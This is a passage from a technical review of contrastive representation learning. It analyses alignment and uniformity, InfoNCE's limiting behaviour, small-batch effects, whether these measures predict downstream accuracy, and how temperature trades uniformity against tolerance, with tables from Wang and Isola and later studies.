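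$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log C(u_k)=-\hat H+\text{constant}$$

Here Ĥ estimates the entropy of the features. It replaces each feature with a bell-shaped von Mises–Fisher density, then averages the negative log of the resulting density over the features. The temperature τ sets the width of the bells, about 18 degrees in each direction at τ = 0.1. Lowering the crowding term raises this estimate.

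The estimate counts each feature as its own neighbour. If τ is very small for the size of the dataset, each feature is close only to itself, and the estimate hardly depends on how the features are arranged.

In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the quantity more exactly as a cross-entropy between the feature distribution and a blurred copy of itself. They prove that it approaches the true entropy as τ falls to zero if the features have a continuous density that is positive everywhere on the sphere. A finite set of points has no such density, so for real datasets the quantity can be interpreted as an entropy only for the blurred distribution.

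The entropy reading also clarifies how this account differs from the older one based on mutual information. The information that two views share can be written as

$$I(f(x);f(y))=H(f(x))-H(f(x)\mid f(y))$$

Uniformity raises the entropy H(f(x)). But alignment is stricter than low conditional entropy, because it requires the two views' features to be close, not just that one determine the other. Suppose every positive pair had one colour view and one grey view, and the encoder sent them to opposite points. Each feature would determine the other exactly, but alignment would be as bad as possible.

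### How far an encoder is from the ideal

Zhao and colleagues turn the theorem into an exact account of how much each imperfection costs. Let β = 1/τ, and let Δ be half of one minus the mean cosine of positive pairs, so that Δ is 0 under perfect alignment and 0.5 when partners are on average at right angles. In the limit of infinitely many negatives, the loss exceeds its ideal value by

$$\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^\star=2\beta\Delta+\mathcal{U}$$

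The uniformity excess 𝒰 is the crowding term minus its value for the uniform distribution, so 𝒰 is zero only for that distribution. The formula assumes that both views in a pair have the same feature distribution, which holds when the same random augmentation process produces them.

If τ = 0.5 and the mean cosine between positive pairs is 0.9, then β = 2, Δ = 0.05 and misalignment adds 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the loss. At τ = 0.1, the same features add 1.0. Complete failures of uniformity and alignment add similar amounts. At τ = 0.1 in 128 dimensions, collapse adds 9.6, all from uniformity excess, while a uniform encoder whose positive pairs are unrelated adds 10, all from misalignment.

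Zhao and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data. Each pair of views shares a random "content" direction in eight dimensions, and each view has its own random "style". An encoder that recovers the content and ignores the style is perfectly aligned and uniform. With τ = 0.2, their results imply that imperfect alignment added about 0.08 to the contrastive loss for InfoNCE, and imperfect uniformity added 0.02. For VICReg, which constrains variances and covariances instead of using negatives, the figures were about 0.10 and 1.38. Both methods had learned to match views, and nearly all of the difference in contrastive loss came from the spread of the features.

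### Whether an encoder can reach both optima

Theorem 1 gives the minimiser of each term separately. An encoder that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform would therefore minimise their sum, but such an encoder may not exist. If it doesn't, the theorem does not establish which encoder minimises the sum.

Wang and Isola show that uniformity alone is achievable if the inputs have at least m − 1 dimensions and the data distribution has a bounded density.

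A finite dataset can't have both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity, because perfect alignment leaves at most one point per photograph. With 50,000 photographs, one negative in 50,000 is then a view of the anchor's own photograph, with a similarity of 1. If the 50,000 points are random draws from the uniform distribution in 128 dimensions, the uniformity term exceeds its minimum by about 0.0001 at τ = 0.5, 0.26 at τ = 0.1 and 7.6 at τ = 0.05. The conflict therefore has almost no effect on the loss at moderate temperatures, but a large one at low temperatures.

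Chains of positive pairs cause a more serious conflict between alignment and uniformity. If training can pair A with B and B with C, perfect alignment maps all three to the same point. If such chains link the whole dataset, perfect alignment collapses every input to one point, and the theorem does not give the best compromise.

Other work describes that compromise. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the limiting loss as a cross-entropy between the true distribution of an anchor's partners and the distribution that the model assigns to them. The loss is lowest when the two match, so the similarity of two views should reflect how often they form a pair. Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, derive a similar target for a finite number of candidates n. Let c₁ be the probability that two particular views form a positive pair, and c₂ the probability that they meet as independent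 draws. The expected gradient vanishes when the softmax probability of the pair is

$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+(n-1)\,c_2}$$

If the two views meet equally often in both ways, this probability is 1/n, the same as for a random guess. In a synthetic test with three types of view, the measured probabilities were within about 6% of the predictions.

Cai and colleagues analyse the compromise by treating the average similarity between partners at each point z of the sphere as fixed, and they write U(z) for its negative. At low temperatures, the best density of features is then approximately proportional to e^(−U(z)/τ). If the similarity is equally high everywhere, this is the uniform distribution, as in Theorem 1. If it is higher in some regions, the features gather in those regions and spread out within them. Cai and colleagues therefore see uniformity as a tie-breaker among well-aligned arrangements rather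 than a force that opposes alignment. This is useful for intuition, but in real training U changes whenever the encoder does.

Even where an ideal encoder exists, training may not find it. The theorem covers all functions from inputs to the sphere, while gradient descent searches only those that one network can represent, from one starting point. Zhao and colleagues observed this with their own loss, shared Gaussianization plus an alignment penalty, which has the same ideal solutions as InfoNCE. Networks trained with InfoNCE reached a lower value of that loss (0.0017) than networks trained on it directly (0.0036).

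### Small batches

Wang and Isola prove that, with a single negative, an encoder that is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform minimises the loss exactly, if one exists. For larger finite numbers of negatives, the answer is less clear. *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (Koromilas, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2024) lists the minimiser of the expected loss at finite batch sizes as unknown for InfoNCE, SimCLR's version of it, and DCL, which leaves the partner out of the denominator, although all three approach the limit in Theorem 1.

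The average logarithm of a random sum depends on how many terms the sum has, so changing the batch size changes the loss that training minimises as well as the noise in its gradients. However, Cai and colleagues show that as M grows, not only the value of the loss but also its gradient, which training follows, approaches that of the limiting loss. Their proof assumes independent negatives, but in practice the negatives are usually the other items in the batch.

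Koromilas and colleagues prove that, for a single batch of at most m + 1 items in m dimensions, the best arrangement makes partners coincide and places the items at the corners of a regular simplex, where all distances are equal. For example, three items on a circle form an equilateral triangle. In 128 dimensions, the result covers batches of up to 129 items, far fewer than SimCLR's 8,192.

An arrangement of embeddings that is optimal within each batch may not be optimal across the whole dataset. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) analyses training in which the same items always share a batch. Suppose four items are split into two fixed batches of two. Minimising the loss puts items 1 and 2 at opposite points, and likewise items 3 and 4, but the loss includes no comparisons between batches. Items 1 and 3 can therefore land on the same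 point without increasing the loss. In general, the similarities between different items have the same mean as in full-batch training but a higher variance, and the bounds on that variance rise as batches shrink.

In practice, training reshuffles the batches, which should weaken this effect. Lee and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with random batches and found a variance of 0.165 with batches of 32 and 0.140 with batches of 512. The trend agrees with their theory, but the difference is small compared with the total. Uniform features in 128 dimensions would have a variance of only 0.008, so most of the observed variance must come from something else, such as real resemblance between images. Adding a penalty on this variance improved accuracy, especially with small batches, but Lee and colleagues warn that the penalty may also suppress meaningful structure.

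The temperature can also change what the loss requires on a finite dataset. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) includes results for a fixed set of N pairs as τ approaches zero. The InfoNCE loss then falls to zero as long as each item is closer to its partner than to any other item by some fixed margin. A perfectly aligned encoder meets this condition even if it squeezes 1,000 distinct points into one small patch. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it holds τ fixed while M grows. A wider margin does make the loss fall faster, so at any given low temperature, moving nearest neighbours apart still lowers the loss.

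Koromilas and colleagues propose two ways to make small batches behave more like the large-batch limit. The first, a loss called DHEL, removes the anchor's partner from the denominator and compares each anchor with only one view of every other item. The second uses kernel losses, which drop the logarithm and average a function of distance, such as the Gaussian potential, over pairs. The expected value of these kernel losses does not depend on batch size, so an encoder that is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, if one exists, minimises them at any batch size.

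In tests on four image datasets with batches of 32 to 256, DHEL had a higher median accuracy than SimCLR at every batch size, and the kernel losses also beat SimCLR. DHEL's higher accuracy came with features that were more uniform than SimCLR's but less aligned.

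## Do the two measures predict performance on later tasks?

Alignment and uniformity are useful for identifying failed encoders but much less useful for ranking encoders that work. In 2020, Wang and Isola reported strong agreement between the two measures and downstream performance on four datasets, which is a broader claim than their data and later studies support.

### The 2020 experiments

Wang and Isola trained 523 encoders without labels, then measured each one's alignment loss, uniformity loss and performance on a later task.

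| Dataset | Encoders | Positive pairs | Later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, small photographs in ten classes | 306 | Two views of one image | Naming the class |
| NYU-Depth-V2, indoor scenes | 64 | Two views of one image | Estimating the depth of each point in the scene |
| ImageNet-100, a random 100 of ImageNet's classes | 45 | Two views of one image | Naming the class |
| BookCorpus, sentences from books | 108 | Neighbouring sentences | Telling positive film and product reviews from negative ones |

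The classification tasks used linear classifiers on frozen features, and STL-10 also used a five-nearest-neighbour classifier. For the depth task, a small convolutional network predicted depth from the activations of an intermediate layer.

Each encoder's training loss was a weighted sum of the contrastive, alignment and uniformity losses, often with one or two weights set to zero. Wang and Isola also varied the temperature, the power α (1 or 2), the uniformity parameter t (1 to 8), the batch size, the number of output dimensions, the learning rate and the length of training. Some encoders started from a pretrained network.

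They then plotted each encoder as a point, placed by its two losses and coloured by its performance. On all four datasets, the encoders with low values for both losses performed well. But Wang and Isola judged the "strong agreement" by eye. They give no correlation coefficients, and readers can't calculate any because the appendix lists each encoder's performance without its alignment or uniformity.

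Part of that agreement may come from encoders that nobody would use. The table shows STL-10 encoders trained with equal or nearly equal weights on alignment and uniformity, in batches of 768. The middle column gives the lowest possible uniformity loss for t = 2.

| Output dimensions | Lowest possible uniformity loss | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.58 | 29.05% |
| 3 | −2.08 | 41.40% |
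| 16 | −3.51 | 70.25% |
| 64 | −3.88 | 77.94% |
| 128 | −3.94 | 81.15% |

The plot would show a clear trend even if the measures could not pick the better of two good 128-dimensional encoders, because some of the 306 encoders had few outputs and others collapsed. At least 20 had 64 outputs or fewer. An encoder with two outputs, for example, has a poor uniformity loss however evenly it spreads its features, and it gives a linear classifier only two numbers to use. The collapsed encoders scored exactly 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

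### Training on the two measures alone

A more demanding test is to train encoders on a weighted sum of the alignment and uniformity losses instead of the contrastive loss. If these two properties are what make contrastive features useful, the encoders should do about as well as contrastively trained ones.

| Task | Best with contrastive loss | Best with alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
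| ImageNet-100, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| Full ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| NYU-Depth-V2, squared error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Product reviews, accuracy | 83.86% | 80.95% |

For images, training with only the alignment and uniformity losses is enough to match the performance of contrastive learning. This is the strongest result in the 2020 paper because it shows that the softmax is not essential for images.

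The evidence that encoders trained on the two measures outperform those trained with a contrastive loss is weaker. The difference on STL-10 is 55 of the 8,000 validation images. On full ImageNet, Wang and Isola compare one run with the average of five, whose standard deviation was 0.1 points. On ImageNet-100, the best of 37 encoders trained on both measures beat the best of only six contrastive encoders. None of those six used a temperature between 0.07 and 0.5, although the best temperature on STL-10 was 0.19.

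The two methods are nearly tied on depth prediction. Halving the weight of the contrastive loss at τ = 0.1 doesn't change what minimises that loss, but it reduced the depth error from 0.7124 to 0.7024, which is ten times the difference between the two methods. When the depth network used an earlier layer of the same two encoders, the contrastive encoder had a slightly lower error, at 0.7575 against 0.7592.

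Wang and Isola suggest that direct training can win because the contrastive loss optimises the two properties only in the limit of infinitely many negatives. If so, the advantage should shrink as batches grow. Their appendix allows a check on STL-10:

| Batch size | Contrastive loss, τ = 0.5 | Alignment and uniformity | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.59% | 74.68% | 5.09 |
| 32 | 73.39% | 78.04% | 4.65 |
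| 64 | 74.59% | 79.25% | 4.66 |
| 128 | 75.26% | 79.55% | 4.29 |
| 768 | 76.66% | 81.15% | 4.49 |

The difference barely changes when the batch size grows 48-fold. However, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.19 at the largest batch size raises the contrastive result to 80.46% and removes most of the difference. Temperature therefore seems to explain more of the advantage than the number of negatives does.

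### The text results

On the text tasks, direct training scored 3.75 points lower than contrastive learning on film reviews and 2.91 points lower on product reviews. This does not fit the claim in the paper's abstract that direct training gives "comparable or better performance". An unmodified version of the sentence method, Quick-Thought Vectors, also did better than direct training, scoring 77.23% on film reviews and 83.07% on product reviews.

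Wang and Isola do not explain the deficit. One plausible cause is the chains of positive pairs from the previous section. Each sentence forms a pair with the next one, so a perfectly aligned encoder would map a whole book to a single point. Minimising the contrastive loss and minimising the weighted sum may then lead to different compromises between alignment and uniformity.

The text encoders were also far more sensitive to their settings. With t = 5, changing the weights on alignment and uniformity from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.83 and 0.17 cut film-review accuracy from 73.76% to 56.33%, where guessing would give about 50%. Wang and Isola may therefore have missed better settings for direct training, although they tried dozens of combinations.

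### The balance between the two

Wang and Isola argue that a good encoder needs both alignment and uniformity, because accuracy follows an inverted U as the relative weights on the two losses change. They plot this curve for STL-10. Their ImageNet-100 results, reported as numbers, follow the same pattern with t = 2 and weights that add up to 2.

| Weight on alignment | Weight on uniformity | Accuracy |
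|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.22% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.00% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 69.16% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 72.06% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 72.78% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 71.48% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 70.44% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 68.10% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.92% |

Guessing gives 1% accuracy here. With too little weight on uniformity, the encoder does no better than that, as one would expect from collapse. With no weight on alignment, the loss does not pull two views of the same image together, and accuracy is almost as bad.

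Between these failures, accuracy stays within five points of its peak as the ratio of the weights goes from 4:1 to 1:9. So the sweep is strong evidence that training needs some of each property, but only weak evidence about how much of each it needs.

The best balance also depends on the data. On film reviews with t = 2, weighting alignment 0.7 and uniformity 0.3 gave 73.76%, while equal weights gave 55.76%.

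### Does the fine-tuning test show causation?

Encoders that differ in their two scores usually differ in other ways too, so a correlation between scores and accuracy does not show that the scores themselves matter. To test whether they do, Wang and Isola took an STL-10 encoder trained at a poor temperature, τ = 2.5, and continued training it on the alignment loss, the uniformity loss or both. Training on both losses steadily raised accuracy, while training on only one improved that measure but worsened the other measure and accuracy. Wang and Isola conclude that the two measures "causally affect" downstream performance.

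The appendix contains a set of 12-epoch runs that appear to start from this encoder, which scored 65.33%.

| Weight on alignment | Weight on uniformity | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.00% |
| 0 | 1 | 39.45% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 73.94% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 72.18% |
| 1 | 1 | 66.83% |
| 2 | 2 | 61.93% |

These large effects support a causal claim about the training losses, because adding the second loss from the same starting point turns failure into improvement. They don't isolate alignment and uniformity as the cause, since each training step also changes other properties of the features. A cleaner experiment would reach the same alignment and uniformity scores in several different ways and check whether accuracy was the same each time.

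The last four rows of the table also show that the outcome depends on more than the choice of losses. All four runs weight the two losses equally, but the run with the largest weights ended with lower accuracy than it started with. Large weights act like a high learning rate, which may have damaged the features. Without each run's final alignment and uniformity, we cannot tell whether accuracy followed the two measures.

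Most of the improvement was also confined to the output layer. In the best of these runs, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the outputs but only from 76.31% to 77.05% on an earlier layer. Engineers usually keep an earlier layer for later tasks, so fixing the output's geometry may help less in practice than the 8.6-point gain suggests.

Finally, the test covers one starting encoder on one dataset. It also can't show that good scores guarantee good performance on later tasks, and a later section describes constructed counterexamples in which they don't.

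### Ranking encoders that work

Using these measures to choose between two working encoders is also difficult because there is no agreed way to weigh alignment against uniformity. If one encoder is better aligned and the other is more uniform, the measures don't predict which will perform better on later tasks.

The CIFAR-100 results of Fang and colleagues, tabulated earlier, include both measures and accuracy for eight encoders, which form 28 pairs. In 25 of these pairs, one encoder has better alignment and the other has better uniformity. In the other three, uniformity is tied to two decimal places, and the better-aligned encoder is less accurate each time.

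Rank correlations can be calculated from the same eight encoders, where 1 means that two orderings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Better uniformity goes with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for Fang and colleagues' own Wasserstein measure. For alignment the correlation is 0.83 in the opposite direction, so encoders with *worse* alignment tended to be more accurate. The likely reason is partial collapse, which brings all features closer together, including those of positive pairs. Eight encoders from three methods are too few for precise estimates, but they are enough to show that a low alignment loss is not by itself a good sign.

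*Deep Augmentation* (2023) applies random changes such as dropout inside the network rather than only to its input. It found that encoders with matching alignment and uniformity scores still performed differently on later tasks.

The measures were more useful for explaining sentence encoders. In *SimCSE* (2021), Gao, Yao and Chen passed each sentence through the language model BERT twice. Dropout switched off different random units each time, and the two outputs formed a positive pair. The resulting embeddings had an average rank correlation of 76.3% with human judgements of sentence similarity. A version trained on labelled sentence pairs reached 81.6%.

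The two measures may explain these gains. BERT's original embeddings were well aligned but far from uniform. Earlier methods that spread them out after training also made their alignment worse. SimCSE spread them out while keeping alignment good, and training on labelled pairs improved alignment further. However, Gao and colleagues calculated alignment on pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent in meaning, so the score already included the kind of human judgement it was meant to predict. Ordinary unlabelled datasets don't have such ratings.

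### A test in particle physics

In *CLEAR*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in particle physics. They trained a network on simulated data from BESIII, a particle detector in Beijing. Each input, called an event, lists the particles that the detector records when a J/ψ particle decays. The main task is to identify which of 100 decay channels, or ways of decaying, produced the event. Two events from the same channel form a positive pair, so this training uses labels. The network also learns to reconstruct a particle hidden from its input.

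For the comparison, they replaced InfoNCE with

$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda)=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}}{1+\lambda}$$

so that λ sets the weight on uniformity relative to alignment. With λ = 0 the features collapsed. The table gives accuracy for some of the other settings.

| Training | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
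| Hidden-particle task only | 51.50% | 61.90% | 68.09% |
| λ = 0.1 | 58.99% | 64.60% | 68.81% |
| λ = 1 | 63.26% | 66.85% | 70.24% |
| λ = 10 | 62.06% | 65.35% | 68.64% |
| InfoNCE | 64.47% | 68.44% | 71.91% |

Equal weighting was the best of the five values of λ in every test, including a fourth that used a small nonlinear classifier, but InfoNCE stayed 1.21 to 1.67 points ahead. Equal weighting reproduced 91% of InfoNCE's gain over the hidden-particle task alone in the nearest-neighbour test, 76% in the linear probe and only 56% after fine-tuning. InfoNCE apparently contributes something that the weighted sum does not, and the nearest-neighbour test shows it least.

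The settings may account for some of this difference. Chen and colleagues used t = 2 throughout and trained InfoNCE at τ = 0.1, where its crowding term corresponds to t = 5. On ImageNet-100, Wang and Isola's accuracy rose from 73.48% to 74.60% when they changed t from 2 to 3 and kept the weights fixed. Chen and colleagues also suggest that changing the balance may not help to separate channels that end in the same particles but pass through different short-lived ones.

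The same family of encoders worked best with a different balance on a second task, detecting events from decay channels absent from training. Chen and colleagues froze each encoder and scored events by how far their features lay from those of familiar events. They report the probability that an unfamiliar event scores higher than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. In the hardest cases, where unfamiliar channels end in the same particles as familiar ones, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 increased this probability from 0.77 to 0.86 on one test set and from 0.65 to 0.73 on another. InfoNCE scored 0.77 and 0.64 on the same two sets.

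The encoder with λ = 10 was clearly better than InfoNCE at detecting unfamiliar events and clearly worse at classifying familiar ones. No single score computed from alignment and uniformity could rank these two encoders correctly for both tasks. This makes sense because a classifier benefits when events from the same channel are close together, while a detector of new channels needs features that preserve differences the training labels don't capture.

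### Features without a fixed length

In another case, the alignment loss got worse while the model improved. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Their internal activations can also serve as features. During training on CIFAR-10, the alignment loss of a model's features rose while the quality of its generated images improved steadily by FID, a standard measure that compares them statistically with real ones.

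The reason is that these features do not have length one. Li and colleagues split each feature vector into two parts: the average over all altered versions of an image, and a remainder that is specific to one version. If Σₛ and Σ_ξ are the covariance matrices of the two parts, the alignment loss with α = 2 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_\xi)$$

The alignment loss measures an absolute amount of variation, and the total variance of the features grew during training. Suppose the variance of the stable part rises from 4 to 16 and the variance of the remainder rises from 1 to 2. The alignment loss then doubles from 2 to 4, even though the remainder's share of the total variance falls from 20% to 11%.

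Both measures depend on the scale of the features. Doubling the length of every feature vector quadruples the alignment loss and lowers the uniformity loss, even though the angles between features stay the same. This can't happen on the hypersphere, where every feature has the same fixed length. The diffusion result is therefore a reason to normalise features before applying the formulas, not evidence against the measures in their intended setting. Moreover, "better" in that result describes the generated images rather than accuracy on a later task.

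### Other predictors that need no labels

Several other measures try to predict the quality of features without labels. One of the best known is RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues introduced in *RankMe* (2023). It estimates how many dimensions the features effectively use:

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

Here p_k is the k-th singular value of the feature matrix, divided by the sum of all singular values. If the features spread evenly over m dimensions, RankMe equals m. RankMe therefore falls sharply under dimensional collapse, while the uniformity loss barely changes.

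Garrido and colleagues found that choosing training settings by RankMe gave only slightly lower accuracy than choosing them by labelled data, even though RankMe has no alignment term and random vectors would score close to the maximum. RankMe can still work because the encoders under comparison have all been trained to pull positive pairs together, so what remains to be measured is how much of the space each one uses. The correlations from Fang and colleagues' encoders are consistent with this explanation, since both measures of spread predicted accuracy but alignment did not.

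Li and colleagues propose a measure that combines stability with spread, the Invariant Contamination Ratio (ICR):

$$\text{ICR}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_\xi^{-1}\Sigma_s\right)}$$

The trace, divided by the number of dimensions d, is the average ratio of stable to version-specific variation. A low ICR means that differences between images dominate differences between altered versions of the same image. Reversible linear transformations of the features, such as multiplying them all by a constant, do not change ICR. They also do not change the best accuracy that an unrestricted linear classifier could reach, so ICR is well suited to use alongside the linear probe.

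A diffusion model's features depend on how much noise the input contains, so Li and colleagues tested whether ICR could identify the best noise level. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the level with the lowest ICR gave the highest classification accuracy. They then trained a model on only 4,096 CIFAR-10 images until it had memorised many of them. For this model, accuracy fell steadily and ICR rose as noise increased. These tests compare features from one model at different noise levels, which is easier than ranking models trained in different ways.

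Li and colleagues also compared ICR with two clustering measures as signs of memorisation during training: the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, and class separation, which requires true labels. Both clustering measures levelled off early, while ICR continued to track the amount of memorisation. The section on augmentation overlap describes ARC, another label-free measure, which is based on how much the augmented views of different items overlap.

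## How temperature trades uniformity against closeness of similar items

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, use "tolerance" to mean how close different items of the same class are to each other, which neither alignment nor uniformity measures. They found that raising the temperature τ of the contrastive loss increases tolerance and reduces uniformity, and that accuracy is highest at an intermediate temperature.

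### Tolerance and false negatives

Tolerance is the average similarity between the features of two items from the same class:

$$T=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\;\middle|\;x\text{ and }y\text{ have the same class}\right]$$

Tolerance is 1 if each class occupies a single point, and close to 0 if items in the same class are no more similar than random vectors. Unlike the other two measures, it requires labels. A completely collapsed encoder also scores 1, so high tolerance is not a good sign by itself.

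Training tends to reduce tolerance because the loss also pushes the anchor away from negatives in its own class, called false negatives. On CIFAR-10, these make up about a tenth of all negatives.

In high dimensions, perfect uniformity keeps tolerance close to zero. Even if a class with a tenth of the data fills the most compact possible region of a 128-dimensional hypersphere, its tolerance is only 0.024, because most vectors in that region are nearly at right angles to each other. But a small departure from uniformity allows much higher tolerance. If ten classes each lean towards their own direction and otherwise spread evenly, a tolerance of 0.18 raises the uniformity loss (with t = 2) only from −3.94 to −3.92. So if uniformity falls much further than this as tolerance rises, the cause must be the way training treats negatives, not the geometry of the sphere.

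### How strongly the loss pushes each negative

Write s₊ for the anchor's similarity to its partner and s_j for its similarity to negative j. Differentiating the contrastive loss for one anchor with respect to each similarity gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}=\frac{P_j}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k P_k$$

where P_j is the softmax probability of negative j. The pull on the partner therefore equals the sum of the pushes on all the negatives. The share of the push that falls on negative j is

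$$r_j=\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The denominator is the same for every negative, so the push is proportional to exp(s_j/τ). If two negatives have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss pushes the closer one e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times as hard as the other at τ = 0.1, but only e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as hard at τ = 1.

The same formula shows how much of the push can fall on false negatives. Suppose 16 of SimCLR's 16,382 negatives are in the same class as the anchor and have a similarity of 0.5 to it, while all the others have a similarity of 0. Those 16 are 0.1% of the negatives, but they receive 0.3% of the push at τ = 0.5, 13% at τ = 0.1 and 55% at τ = 0.07.

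### Very small and very large temperatures

As τ approaches zero, only the most similar negative matters. If its similarity is s_max, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max}-s_+,\,0)$$

This limit is zero once the partner is closer to the anchor than every negative, however small the margin. Wang and Liu trained networks directly on it, and the networks learned nothing useful.

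As τ grows without limit, the loss pushes all negatives equally. For a large number of candidates N, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\bar{s}-s_+\right)+\log N$$

where s̄ is the average similarity to the negatives. This is the average dot product again, which two opposite clusters minimise just as well as a uniform distribution does. Wang and Liu call this limit the simple loss.

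In theory, changing the temperature τ need not change the network's training target. Cheng and colleagues point out that their target probability for each pair does not depend on τ, although a lower τ lets the network reach the target with a smaller change in similarity. For the partner to be 100 times as probable as some negative, the similarity gap must be 0.46 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1 it would have to be 4.6, which is impossible because similarities range only from −1 to 1. The temperature therefore determines which targets an encoder can reach and how far apart it must place items to reach them.

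### Accuracy at twelve temperatures

Wang and Liu trained encoders for 200 epochs each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and a smaller ResNet-18 for the others, and measured linear-probe accuracy.

| τ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76.10% | 49.80% | 88.96% | 63.91% |
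| 0.07 | 79.75% | 51.82% | 92.55% | 71.53% |
| 0.1 | 81.82% | 52.46% | 94.21% | 74.59% |
| 0.2 | 83.78% | 56.05% | 95.46% | 75.41% |
| 0.3 | 83.27% | 56.44% | 95.47% | 75.10% |
| 0.4 | 83.22% | 55.47% | 95.36% | 72.98% |
| 0.5 | 82.54% | 54.17% | 94.66% | 71.10% |
| 0.6 | 82.97% | 53.05% | 94.47% | 70.47% |
| 0.7 | 82.69% | 50.99% | 94.17% | 69.03% |
| 0.8 | 82.67% | 50.08% | 93.22% | 67.91% |
| 0.9 | 81.97% | 50.21% | 92.66% | 65.93% |
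| 1.0 | 82.21% | 48.33% | 92.07% | 65.49% |

Accuracy peaks at τ = 0.2 or 0.3 on every dataset. At τ = 0.07, the encoders were more uniform than at τ = 0.3 but 2.9 to 4.6 points less accurate. The best features in these experiments are therefore not the most uniform ones. Wang and Isola and the CLEAR study also found that accuracy dropped when they put too much weight on uniformity.

This means that making features more uniform is not always an improvement, even when they are still far from collapse. The result is still consistent with the claim that good features need both alignment and uniformity, because temperature changes alignment too. Wang and Liu found that positive pairs moved closer together as τ rose.

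Wang and Liu attribute the poor results at low temperatures to false negatives, but a comparison of two datasets suggests that something else contributes. False negatives are ten times as common in CIFAR-10 as in ImageNet-100, so if they were the only cause, accuracy should fall more on CIFAR-10. When τ was lowered from 0.2 to 0.05, accuracy fell by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11.5 on ImageNet-100. This comparison isn't decisive, because the networks and images also differ.

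One possible explanation is a vanishing gradient, which *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (Kim and Kim, 2025) identifies as a problem at low temperatures. Suppose an anchor has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0 to each of 4,095 negatives. The pull on the partner is 5.8 at τ = 0.1 but only 0.009 at τ = 0.05, so training nearly stops before the pair is well aligned.

### Training on the nearest negatives

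Wang and Liu also tested a hard contrastive loss, which keeps only the 4,095 negatives nearest to the anchor. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results. The rows marked "simple" use the limit of infinite temperature.

| Loss | τ | Accuracy | Uniformity loss | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07 | 51.82% | −3.86 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 56.44% | −3.60 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 50.99% | −3.18 | 0.33 |
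| Ordinary | 1.0 | 48.33% | −2.96 | 0.34 |
| Simple | – | 39.31% | −2.12 | 0.39 |
| Hard | 0.07 | 50.77% | −3.87 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 56.55% | −3.88 | 0.12 |
| Hard | 0.7 | 57.54% | −3.87 | 0.16 |
| Hard | 1.0 | 56.77% | −3.86 | 0.17 |
| Hard and simple | – | 55.71% | −3.86 | 0.17 |

As the temperature rises, uniformity gets much worse with the ordinary loss but barely changes with the hard loss, even though the hard loss's tolerance almost doubles between τ = 0.07 and τ = 1.0. The severe trade-off is therefore a feature of the ordinary loss, as the calculation with ten classes suggested. Selecting near negatives also raised the simple loss's accuracy from 39.31% to 55.71%, so much of the softmax's benefit seems to come from concentrating on those negatives.

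The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain by uniformity and tolerance. The most accurate encoder (84.84%) used the simple loss with near negatives and had a uniformity loss of −3.85 and a tolerance of 0.030. The ordinary encoder at τ = 0.07 scored slightly better on both measures (−3.86 and 0.04) but was five percentage points less accurate.

False negatives can't easily explain that gap either. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so many of an anchor's 4,095 nearest negatives were probably from its own class. Training that pushed them away still achieved the best result on that dataset, and the section on overlapping augmentations describes a bound under which false negatives do no harm.

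Choosing near negatives also doesn't help on every dataset. Compared with the best ordinary temperature, it gained 1.1 points on both CIFAR datasets but lost 0.2 on SVHN and 0.4 on ImageNet-100.

### Correcting for false negatives

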